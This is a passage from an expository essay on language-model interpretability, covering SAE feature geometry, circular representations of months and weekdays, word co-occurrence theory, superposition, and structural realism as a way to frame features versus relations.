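| SAE, layer 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 |
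| Random | near 0 | 1.1 |

The cloud of features is clearly elongated rather than round, especially in the middle layers. Li and colleagues suggest that these layers may compress information into fewer directions.

A round cloud is again an easy null model to reject. A stricter one would draw random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for the starting vectors of some of their SAEs. This random dictionary would also be elongated, despite having learned no features. It would probably be less elongated than the learned dictionary, because the eigenvalues of the activations fall much more slowly than those of the learned dictionary, as Li and colleagues found.

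That difference suggests that the SAE contributes to the shape. Each decoder vector counts once in the covariance, however rarely its feature is active. If an SAE splits one feature into ten with nearly the same direction, the variance along that direction, measured from zero, grows about tenfold, even though the activations haven't changed. The eigenvalues therefore depend partly on where the SAE placed its features.

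Peter and Søgaard repeated the measurement on TopK SAEs of three sizes, trained on the second layer of the same model. They also found an approximate power law, but with exponents from −0.54 to −0.72, steeper than Li and colleagues' value for layer 12. The exponent must therefore depend on more than the layer, perhaps on the type of SAE or the range of eigenvalues in the fit. Peter and Søgaard read the power law as evidence of a hierarchy among features, but a single stretched Gaussian cloud with no groups or levels can have exactly the same eigenvalues.

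Li and colleagues also estimated how clustered the points are after allowing for the cloud's elongated shape. They subtracted the estimated entropy of the actual cloud from the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, so a larger difference should mean more clustering. They conclude that clustering is strongest in the middle layers but also describe this difference as smaller there, so it is unclear how clustering changes across layers.

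### Dictionaries from untrained models

Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with nearly random decoder vectors scored about as well as fully trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs as usual but randomised the language model. In many settings, the SAEs' interpretability scores were similar to those for a trained model.

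Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared the geometry itself. For *F* features in *d* dimensions, they collect the feature vectors in a matrix *Φ* and define the leverage of feature *i* as

*hᵢ* = *φᵢᵀ*(*ΦΦᵀ*)⁻¹*φᵢ*

Leverage is high for a feature whose direction few others share, and the values always add up to *d*. The least interference with which any linear readout can read all the features, divided by the theoretical minimum for that number of features and dimensions, is

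*R* = *d*(Σ 1/*hᵢ* − *F*) / (*F*(*F* − *d*))

Three directions 120 degrees apart each have a leverage of 2/3, and *R* is 1. For the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), which stood for cat, happy and French, the leverages are 0.82, 0.5 and 0.68, and *R* is 1.13.

The researchers measured *R* for 24 released SAE decoders and 16 released weight matrices from inside another model. All 40 had values between 1.0055 and 1.2018, further from the minimum of 1 than random vectors of the same shape, which had values between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The features in trained dictionaries are therefore spread less evenly than random vectors.

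To find the cause, Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of SAEs that the research group EleutherAI had trained by the same recipe, one for the small model SmolLM2-135M and the other for a copy with random weights. *R* was higher for the trained model in all ten layers, and it stayed between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy. This is good evidence that most of the unevenness comes from what the model learned and not from fitting an SAE, though it rests on one pair of models.

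*R* varied more with layer depth than with dictionary size. In three sets of SAEs for Qwen models, *R* was highest in the middle layers, similar to Li and colleagues' result for Gemma. Two other models didn't follow this pattern. For Pythia 160M, *R* stayed near 1.07 as the dictionary grew from about 5 to 85 features per dimension.

However, *R* can't detect clusters as such. If a dictionary consists of several copies of the same perpendicular directions, every feature belongs to a tight cluster of identical vectors, yet *R* is exactly 1. Features that are never active also affect *R*, although they don't affect the reconstruction. Applying Li and colleagues' lobe test to the two sets of SmolLM2 dictionaries would be a more direct way to measure how much of the clustering the text alone produces.

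## How word statistics produce circles and clusters

Text alone could produce much of this structure, because words with related meanings tend to appear near each other. This is simplest to study in word embeddings, which are learned only from how often pairs of words appear close together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions these statistics are enough to arrange the months in a circle.

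### From counts to vectors

Let *Pᵢ* be the frequency of word *i*, and *Pᵢⱼ* the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of *i* and *j*. If the two words are unrelated, *Pᵢⱼ* equals *PᵢPⱼ*. The normalised co-occurrence is

*Mᵢⱼ* = (*Pᵢⱼ* − *PᵢPⱼ*) / [½(*Pᵢⱼ* + *PᵢPⱼ*)]

This measure is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that appear together three times that often, and −2 for words that never appear together.

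Training a word embedding is approximately the same as choosing vectors whose inner products match *M* as closely as possible. These vectors are built from the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by *M*. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If *v* is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, then word *i* has coordinate √|λ| × *vᵢ* along the corresponding dimension of the embedding. An embedding with *d* dimensions uses the *d* eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values.

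Suppose the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the gap between them, so that January and February appear together as often as November and December, relative to chance. Each row of the months' table is then the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the table a circulant matrix. Sines and cosines are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix, and the co-occurrence values affect only the eigenvalues.

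### Four seasons by hand

Four seasons are enough to show how this works. Suppose that *M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so that list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The full set is:

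| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Coordinates of the four seasons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.74 for all |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.63, 0, −0.63, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | 0, 0.63, 0, −0.63 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.22, −0.22, 0.22, −0.22 |

The first coordinate is the same for every season, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The next two place the seasons in order around a circle of radius 0.63. The last one moves them alternately up and down, which bends the circle slightly into a saddle.

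The circle exists because neighbouring seasons appear together more often than opposite ones. If every pair of different seasons had a value of 0.4, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.6, and no circle would stand out.

For *n* words in a cycle, the eigenvalue of the wave that goes round *k* times is

λₖ = Σ *C*(*g*) cos(2π*kg*/*n*), summed over gaps *g* from 0 to *n* − 1

where *C*(*g*) is the co-occurrence at gap *g*. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue after the constant one, so the leading circle is in calendar order. These statistics can therefore explain the calendar order, which the "clock" method doesn't require.

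In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the months' co-occurrence table was close to circulant and that co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with the distance between months, except for each month with itself. That exception adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and does not change the eigenvectors. They left out "May" when they looked for the circle because the word is also a common verb.

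The simplest version of the proof also assumes that *M* has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia, about half of them are negative. The theory still predicts the frequencies of the waves and their sizes relative to one another, but not their overall scale.

### Curves with ends

Years don't wrap around, so the table for them isn't circulant. For an exponential fall in co-occurrence, Karkada and colleagues prove that the components are still waves, but the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The first component mostly rises from the earliest years to the latest. The second has the same value at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle, so a plot of the two is an open arch. Later components go up and down faster, which adds ripples. A wave of frequency *k* has an amplitude of

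√(2σ / (1 + σ²*k*²))

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls with distance. Faster waves are therefore smaller, which is why flat plots show smooth arches and circles while three-dimensional plots reveal ripples.

The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that their word statistics differ from those of other years, which breaks the symmetry.

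The waves also explain why linear readouts work on curved representations. A sum of waves can approximate a steadily rising line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. For words in a cycle, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best linear readout falls at least as fast as 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of components it uses. Adding components also improved the readout of calendar years, which form a line with two ends rather than a cycle.

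This derivation applies only partly to the ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts. No word stands for "42 characters so far", so word co-occurrence can't be the direct cause. But the derivation requires only that similarity depend on distance, and a model's internal counts could have that property for other reasons.

Places have two coordinates instead of one. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance on the map and calculated the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, for instance from one side to the other, and real models' embeddings show similar patterns. They chose the formula's two constants by eye, but report that the patterns hardly depend on them.

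### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The derivation starts from how often months appear near each other, but the circle still appears without that information. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for all 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors were close to the original values of those entries.

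The missing information comes from other words. December and January both often appear near "ski", while July appears more often near "beach". A model with limited dimensions has to put December and January in similar directions to give them both large inner products with "ski" and many other winter words.

A smaller table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. The researchers had selected the seasonal words by how their vectors lined up with those of the months, so their success is not surprising. Randomly chosen words also helped, but less.

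They explain the result with a model in which the time of year, *t*, affects how often each word appears:

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*)[1 + *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*)]

Here *tᵢ* is the time of year when word *i* is most common, and *g* is a curve that is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)[1 + *K*(*tᵢ* − *tⱼ*)]

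where *K*(Δ) is the average of *g*(*u*)*g*(*u* + Δ) over the year. For example, suppose *g* is a cosine wave of height 0.8, so that each word is 80% more common than usual at its peak and 80% less common six months later. *K* is then 0.32 times the cosine of the difference in season. Two words that both peak in January appear together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and a January word and a July word 0.68 times as often. The dependence on the gap alone no longer has to be an assumption about months, because it follows from a shared cause.

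This also explains why the circle is robust. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. With 1,200 of them spread evenly over the year, it is 100 times as large as with the twelve months alone, so erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the eigenvector.

The model is idealised, since real words don't all have the same seasonal curve. The experiment also changed the co-occurrence table rather than the text, so sentences that mention two months still counted towards each month's co-occurrence with the other words in them. But the experiment shows that the position of "January" in these embeddings depends on thousands of words besides the other months, which matters for whether relations are more basic than features.

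### When interference helps

Correlations between words also change how superposition works. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features were mostly independent, interference was a source of error, and the best arrangements were polytopes. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on word occurrences in Wikipedia. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which common words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network compressed the list to *m* numbers and rebuilt it from them.

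Interference can help a network reconstruct words that appear together. Suppose two words always appear together and the network stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. When the words are present, each output gets 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

It also needs smaller weights. The squared weights in this example add up to 1, compared with 2 for two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Many models, including language models, are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the variation in the data fits into *m* dimensions, a network can reconstruct it with squared weights that add up to *m*. Giving each of the 10,000 words its own vector of length 1 would bring the total to 10,000. Weight decay therefore favours solutions that exploit correlations,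 especially when *m* is small.

Real words are less closely tied than in this example, so the network combines constructive interference with the filtering seen in toy models. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network's output for it is about 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raise that output, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contain "Christmas". If the related words appear without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU keep the output low. "Beatles" depends on context even more. The network can hardly reconstruct it alone but does fairly well when related words are present.

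In an experiment with 12 artificial features, the arrangement depends on the number of dimensions available. The features are correlated like the months, so neighbours tend to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranges them in a circle. With six to ten, it places them in antipodal pairs, and the ReLU removes the negative interference. Six dimensions are enough for this because each pair needs only one. With twelve, every feature gets its own perpendicular direction.

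The results for real words were similar. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they appear with. In larger networks, the months became almost perpendicular to one another, but the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, were still arranged in order.

Constructive interference also produces clusters like those in the dictionaries of language models. UMAP maps of 200-dimensional word vectors showed groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The groups were weaker at 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters.

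Clusters formed even among words that the network reconstructed badly. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the network learns a word's rough position from the words around it before having the capacity to represent the word accurately. So a feature's presence in a sensible cluster is weak evidence that the model represents that feature well.

The two theories differ on what happens when a model has enough dimensions to give each month its own direction. The autoencoder only has to rebuild its input, so it no longer arranges the months in a circle. A word embedding's inner products have to match the co-occurrence table, so its months form a circle however many dimensions it has. Language models choose the next word by taking inner products with word vectors, which is a reason to expect them to behave more like word embeddings, but neither paper tests this.

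### Circles without co-occurrence

Some circles form without correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so no two numbers occurred together more often than any others, but the network still learned circles. A second network received the names of two US cities and had to answer with one of eight compass directions. It learned a map of the cities, and a linear readout fitted to some of them predicted the coordinates of the others with an *R*² of 0.98.

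To account for these cases, they distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "January". A value-coding feature gives a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Presence-coding features can form a circle because of correlations in the data, whereas value-coding features form one because the network's calculation requires the sine and cosine.

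In both small networks, the value-coding features did most of the work:

| | Compass directions | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93% | 94% |
| Only the value-coding directions removed | 22% | 3% |

The distinction helps explain the calendar circles in language models. Llama 3.1 8B uses base-10 circles rather than the circle of months to add months, and weekdays in several models behave like seven separate states. Both findings are consistent with features that each encode the presence of a particular month or weekday and whose arrangement comes from text. On this view, the circle of months is not evidence against the claim that each feature has a single direction, because twelve such features can form a circle.

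Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement of features matches how those features occur together. This test works for their small networks, where the inputs are uncorrelated. It is less decisive for months, because a model could have another reason to arrange them in a circle besides how they occur together.

### What distance along a curve means

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask when distances between representations match distances between the concepts they represent. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as years, where the distance is the number of years between them.

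They make two assumptions. Each value has its own point on the unit sphere in activation space, and these points change continuously with the value. For nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth function *g* of the squared distance *d*², and it falls as the distance grows. Two points on the unit sphere with cosine similarity *s* are √(2 − 2*s*) apart. For a small step, this is approximately

√(−2*g′*(0)) × *d*

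where *g′*(0) is the slope of *g* at zero. Every small step is stretched by the same factor, and so is any path made up of small steps. If neighbouring years are 0.1 apart, for instance, a stretch of 20 years has a length of about 2 along the curve, however much the curve ripples. The straight-line distance between its ends could be much shorter.

Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, using the SAE features that Engels and colleagues had found. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but the distances between them did not match the number of years separating them, because recent years were further apart. Distances in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2, matched much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. In one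 of OpenAI's text embedding models, distances between dates of the year matched ordinary calendar distance with a correlation of 0.97. The match for colours around the colour wheel was weaker.

Such a match shows less when researchers are free to choose the distance. Any smooth curve matches perfectly if one defines the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. The logarithmic scale is interesting because it is simple and has a plausible explanation, but the researchers chose it after the ordinary scale failed. For dates and colours, they also had to restrict the comparison to the first few principal components.

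The assumption that co-occurrence depends only on the gap between two years worked fairly well for Wikipedia embeddings, but it would not produce GPT-2's wider spacing of recent years.

### Chords and stars

Shifting every month forward by the same amount is a symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries. In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible moves that can be combined, such as rotations. If every move in a group leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the group determines which wave-like patterns can appear in the embedding, and the text determines how large each one is. For the months, these patterns are again sines and cosines.

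The main new example is the set of 24 major and minor chords in Western music. Transposition shifts all the notes of a chord by the same number of semitones. A shift of two semitones, for example, turns C major into D major. Inversion turns major chords into minor ones. If two chords co-occur just as often after both are transposed or inverted in the same way, the theory predicts planes in which the major chords form one circle and the minor chords form another of the same size, possibly rotated relative to the first.

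The researchers counted which chords appear near each other in 371 Bach chorales. A table with the full symmetry has only 19 independent numbers instead of 300, but it accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure. In the leading plane, each semitone is a step of 150 degrees around a circle. Moving up a fifth, or seven semitones, is a step of 1,050 degrees, which is three full turns minus 30 degrees. Chords a fifth apart are therefore next to each other, in the "circle of fifths" that musicians learn.

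This explains why the order around a circle can differ from the obvious one. Months that are close in time appear together, so the slowest wave dominates. Chords a semitone apart seldom belong to the same key, while chords a fifth apart often do, so a faster wave dominates.

The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings from Bach, but some agreement is guaranteed if the table has the symmetry. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is a better test because the proof doesn't cover it. The similarity there was 0.91. However, Storan and colleagues chose the layer where the pattern was strong and based the predictions on the model's own activations rather than its training data.

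The researchers also studied 188 stars and constellations that earlier researchers had found arranged on a sphere in the activations of large language models. For objects on a sphere, the theory predicts additional patterns that vary faster across the sky, like the ripples on a curve. Five of seven models had these patterns in the predicted order. Embeddings from four stargazing guides showed a weaker version of the sphere, but the researchers had selected these guides because objects close together in the sky tended to be mentioned together in them. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large showed no such tendency.

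### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs about co-occurrence all concern word embeddings. Karkada et al. and Storan et al. both describe the agreement with language models as something they observe but cannot derive. One possible explanation is that language models learn simple word-pair statistics early in training and build on them later.

In Gemma 2 2B, the months and years formed the predicted shapes when Karkada and colleagues used short prompts such as "In the year 1776". But Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations, which the theory does not predict. For US states, the researchers left out the model's largest component because it mainly separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest.

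The theory's biggest gap is that it doesn't account for context. When the prompt is only the name of a month, "May" stays off the circle in every layer of the language model, as it does in word embeddings. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", "May" moves towards its proper place on the circle from layer to layer. Word embeddings use the same vector for "May" in every sentence, so the theory can't describe this movement, and Karkada and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

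## Seven related features or one larger feature

Word statistics can explain why the days of the week form a circle, but not how many features the circle contains. There are three ways to describe it:

- Seven features. Each day has its own direction, and the seven directions stand in certain relations to one another.
- One two-dimensional feature. "Day of the week" is a single variable, and the days are its seven values.
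- A pattern of relations. The model has learned how the days differ from one another, and no day is a feature by itself.

All three fit the same plot, but they lead to different expectations about the rest of the model:

| Description | Expectation | Result for weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Seven features | Activations gather in seven places, and the points between them mean nothing | Activations from web text form seven clusters once one removes the effect of context |
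| One two-dimensional feature | Points between the days have a meaning, or at least the seven days change together | Neither time of day nor uncertainty fills the gaps, but context moves and resizes the whole ring |
| A pattern of relations | The pattern stays the same where the individual vectors differ | Several models have a ring in the same order, each in its own activation space |

The shared order is weak evidence for a pattern without features. These models learned from similar text, so seven separate features would probably end up in the same order too. Relations among the days also can't identify each day by themselves. On an evenly spaced ring, every day has the same set of inner products with the other six, so the pattern doesn't distinguish Monday from Thursday. The ring in Llama 3.1 8B is slightly uneven, but the model still has to connect each position with the right word, which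 requires relations to something outside the ring.

Gupta and colleagues found that context shifts the whole ring and also makes it larger or smaller. The change in size is slightly better evidence for one larger feature than the shift is. The shift fits any of the descriptions, because context can add its own features to the sum. There is no obvious reason for seven unrelated features to grow and shrink together, although a general change in the activation's scale could cause this.

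### What a perfect list of features leaves out

Jake Mendel's 2024 argument, written for Apollo Research, applies even if every feature on a list is correct. His test of understanding is whether you can describe an activation space to someone else, in terms you both understand, well enough for them to build one that works equally well.

Suppose an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, each of its features has an accurate label, and you know exactly when and how strongly each one is active. You give this information to someone else, who has to choose a vector for each feature. Nothing in it determines the vectors' directions, so they choose random ones that are almost at right angles to each other. The resulting space has the same features active on the same texts, but Mendel argues that it contains less relevant information and is less usable by the model. You could also send the original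 decoder vectors, but he doesn't count that as an explanation, because nobody understands the huge table of numbers.

The usual theory of superposition allows the random placement because it deals with how much a feature overlaps with others, not with which ones. For any order of the days around an evenly spaced ring, the squared inner products of each day with all seven add up to 3.5, so calendar order is no better than any other on this measure. Garg and colleagues' construction, in which different features have almost parallel vectors, allows even more freedom in placing them.

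Whether rearranging the vectors loses anything depends on what later layers do. If the new space gave the seven days perpendicular directions, the next layer could move each day back to its old position with a single linear map. With more features than dimensions, a linear map generally can't undo the rearrangement, because where it sends a few independent vectors determines where it sends all the others. The original arrangement then matters if later layers depend on it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's boundary heads do when they compare all character counts with line widths by the same rotation. Llama's weekday sums may not depend on it, because the model could identify which day to convert to a number from any seven distinguishable positions.

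Mendel described three ways in which researchers might fill the gap:

- They might need a separate explanation for each circle, tetrahedron or cluster, with no general theory.
- They might supplement superposition with a theory of where feature vectors go. The closest candidate in 2024 was a tree of general and specific features, but a tree doesn't explain a circle.
- They might replace superposition with a theory in which features are not basic. Mendel considered this quite likely.

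He illustrated replacement with an imaginary space where the distance between two sentences is the difference in their meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. An SAE could find the clusters for "blue" and "boat" and reconstruct the space well, even though the space was built from distances and not from those features.

Later work has made progress on both options. The constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found supplements superposition, because it keeps the feature vectors and explains why some overlap. The theory of word co-occurrence is closer to a replacement, because it derives the vectors and their arrangement from the same calculation, but its proofs cover only word embeddings.

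One objection to Mendel is that the list could include the correlations between features, and that a full set of correlations determines the arrangement. This is true if "correlations" means inner products, because the Gram matrix fixes everything except a rotation or reflection. But the inner products are then the same arrangement in a longer form. An SAE for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features has about 302 million pairs of features, while its decoder vectors contain about 19 million numbers. Mendel had rejected the table of decoder vectors as an explanation, and he was unsure whether a large correlation matrix was any better.

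If "correlations" means how often features are active together, the objection fails in general, because Suvorikova and colleagues proved that joint activity doesn't determine the angles between decoder vectors. The objection works for word embeddings because their training matches inner products to co-occurrence. For these embeddings, a short rule can replace the table. If the similarity of two months depends only on the gap between them, six numbers cover all 66 pairs of different months. Such a rule would be an explanation by Mendel's standard.

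### Treating the circle as one feature

Another reply, from Chris Olah in Anthropic's July 2024 update, is to broaden the idea of a feature. Each point on a circle, together with all its stronger and weaker versions, forms a ray from zero. Each ray has a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday", so a linear readout or a steering vector for Tuesday works as before. A multidimensional feature is then like an infinite, continuous collection of ordinary features, none of which is privileged.

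Bhalla and colleagues go further and want interpretability to treat geometric objects as its basic units. In their model, an ordinary feature is a special case of a manifold, a single ray. They don't claim that real networks fit this model exactly, and they describe their use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

This answers Mendel's argument in the case of the days of the week. If "day of the week" is one item on the list and its description includes a circle, the order of the days is part of the feature, and someone who rebuilds the space will put the days in the right places. But the list still doesn't determine where to place one item relative to another.

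In the word-reconstruction network of Prieto and colleagues, "Christmas" is close to "December", which helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". The two words are separate features by Engels and colleagues' test for irreducibility, because many texts mention December without Christmas. Under their theory, separate features should be almost at right angles, and any remaining overlap is an unwanted result of limited space. The theory doesn't account for overlap that is useful because of what the two words mean.

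Bhalla and colleagues recognise the distinction, and their search for manifolds tries to filter out features that are active together only because their concepts often appear in the same text. That makes sense for finding manifolds, but it leaves the relation between December and Christmas unexplained.

One could enlarge the feature again, to "time of year", and include Christmas, skiing and beaches. But skiing is also related to mountains and sport, and Christmas to religion and shopping. If every relation justifies a merger, we end up with one feature containing the whole dictionary.

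A sensible rule is to merge features into one larger feature only when they exclude each other. A date has only one month, so the months can be values of one variable, but December and Christmas should stay separate because a text can concern both. Under this rule, larger features account for circles and curves but not for relations between different variables, which include most of the large-scale structure in dictionaries, such as the neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

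### Different answers for days and counts

For weekdays, the evidence favours seven features. The gaps between the days seem to have no meaning, so the weekdays fail Olah's test for a single continuous feature. He also asked whether some rays are a particularly natural choice, and the seven spokes are. Uncertainty fits the seven-feature view too, because it moves a point inwards along a spoke, as weakening a single feature would.

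Counting dictionary features would not settle the question. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, has one from GPT-2 small with the automatic label "references to specific days of the week". The label for another feature in the same dictionary adds "particularly Thursday". The number of weekday features also changes with the size of the dictionary. One GPT-2 dictionary with 768 entries has a single weekday feature, while a much larger one has seven features for single days and three that cover several days each.

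The number of weekday features also changes with the size of the dictionary. A GPT-2 dictionary with 768 entries has one weekday feature, while a much larger one has seven features for individual days and three that each cover several days.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a more principled reason to expect one correct list. It compares dictionaries by their total number of features and by *K*, the largest number needed to describe any input. If the data include every combination of features, any different dictionary that is also efficient on these two measures must use at least 2*K* features for some inputs. Informally, a language with one fewer word must use twice as many words to describe some situation. But weekday features don't seem to occur in every combination, because a date can't be both Monday and Tuesday. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer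 seven features to one feature with seven values.

Character counts are better described as one larger feature. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 readouts, one for each count, with a typical error of five characters, so the model doesn't keep 150 sharply separate states. Position along the curve gives the estimated count, and distance from zero gives the confidence of that estimate. The model also shifts the whole curve with one operation, which would be unlikely if each count were an independent feature.

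Gurnee and colleagues found the same kinds of count features in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting by line width. A continuous feature might be expected to produce less stable dictionaries, since many different tilings of a curve are equally good. Here the tiles' positions may be constrained because the curve has a beginning and the tiles get longer as the count rises. Instability alone is poor evidence for a manifold, because it can also have other causes. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of different SAEs is more informative, because it found that the shape of a manifold was more reproducible than the list of features.

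Some ordered quantities are easier to divide into features than others. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined bracket depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, more than two-thirds of the top SAE features responded selectively to depth, including one for a depth of zero and others that peaked at particular depths. For the size of numbers, only 6 to 12 of the top 20 features were selective, their responses were erratic, and none rose steadily with the number. Circles with short periods could explain this, because a feature that depends on the last digit responds to numbers of very different sizes.

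### Relations within a text

The relations between December and Christmas, or between Monday and Tuesday, hold for concepts in general. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider relations that hold in a particular text. If an activation is just the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector, it is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. A network could preserve the difference by applying a separate matrix to each role:

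*r* = *Ax* + *By*

where *x* is the animal on top and *y* is the one underneath. An SAE trained on such activations would probably find two duck features, one for each role. If *A* and *B* are random rotations, the two vectors are almost at right angles, so their similarity doesn't reveal that both concern ducks. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". Finding one linear map that pairs up many features would be good evidence for the idea, but they present it as a conjecture.

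They also discuss earlier evidence that language models link words with matching tags. The tags could be almost random, as long as linked words have similar tags and other words have different ones. A tag carries information only by matching another tag. These tags fit the description of relations without separate features much better than weekdays do.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a broader objection in 2024. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that a complete catalogue of directions with clear meanings would explain everything a network does. For example, a network might use a variable to count how often it has repeated some step. The variable would have a precise role, but nobody could understand it from the text alone.

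His deeper point is that a system can act on knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose one move over another because a long search gave it a better score, without representing why the move is better. In that case, the process is more basic than the features, which are at most a by-product of it.

Llama's date arithmetic supports part of this argument. By tracing the calculation, researchers learned that the model converts August to 8 and adds in base 10, which they could not have learned from either seven features or a circle. But they traced it through explicit representations of the month, the offset and the sum, so it isn't an example of knowledge without representation. Smith's chess example depends on a search program outside the neural network, and he would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind in a language model's weights.

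His argument doesn't support treating relations among features as more basic, either. He holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and by that standard the angle between two features matters only if some later step depends on it.

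## Whether relations are more basic than features

The idea that relations are more basic than the things they relate is much older than language models. Philosophers of science call it structural realism and have worked out the main arguments for and against it.

### Structural realism

Physicists have often succeeded with theories that turned out to be wrong about what exists. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel explained the behaviour of light by vibrations in an elastic solid, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field. If Fresnel was so wrong about what light is, his success looks like luck, and electrons may turn out not to exist either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) recounts John Worrall's 1989 response to this problem. He argued that much of Fresnel's theory survived in Maxwell's,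 but that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". On this view, we can learn from science how unobservable things relate to one another, but not what they are like in themselves.

In 1998 James Ladyman distinguished two versions of structural realism. In the epistemic version, objects have natures of their own, but we can know only their relations. In the ontic version, reality consists of structure. Ladyman argued for the ontic version, and French and Ladyman (2003), in *Remodelling structural realism*, defended it by redescribing objects in structural terms. Part of their case comes from quantum physics, where swapping two electrons makes no measurable difference. Physics therefore leaves open whether each electron is an individual, and they took this as a reason to give up objects and keep the relations.

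Esfeld and Lam (2006), in *Moderate structural realism about space-time*, propose a middle position. They accept that relations need objects to relate, but deny that those objects need intrinsic properties, which an object would have even if nothing else existed. Objects and relations then depend on each other, and neither is more basic. The later *Ontic structural realism as a metaphysics of objects* goes a little further and treats the distinction between objects and relations as conceptual.

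These philosophers were writing about physics. Applied to features, their positions would look like this:

| Position | Claim about physics | Counterpart for features |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (Worrall) | Objects have natures of their own, but we can know only their relations | Features have natures of their own, but we can know only their arrangement |
| Ontic (French and Ladyman) | There are relations but no independent objects | There is an arrangement but no separate features |
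| Moderate (Esfeld and Lam) | Objects exist but have no properties beyond their relations | Features exist, but each is only what its relations make it |

The epistemic position applies poorly to learned features, because researchers can read every number in an open model and run it on any text they like. Nothing about a feature is hidden in the way that the nature of an electron might be. The relations-first view could still take the form of either of the other two positions.

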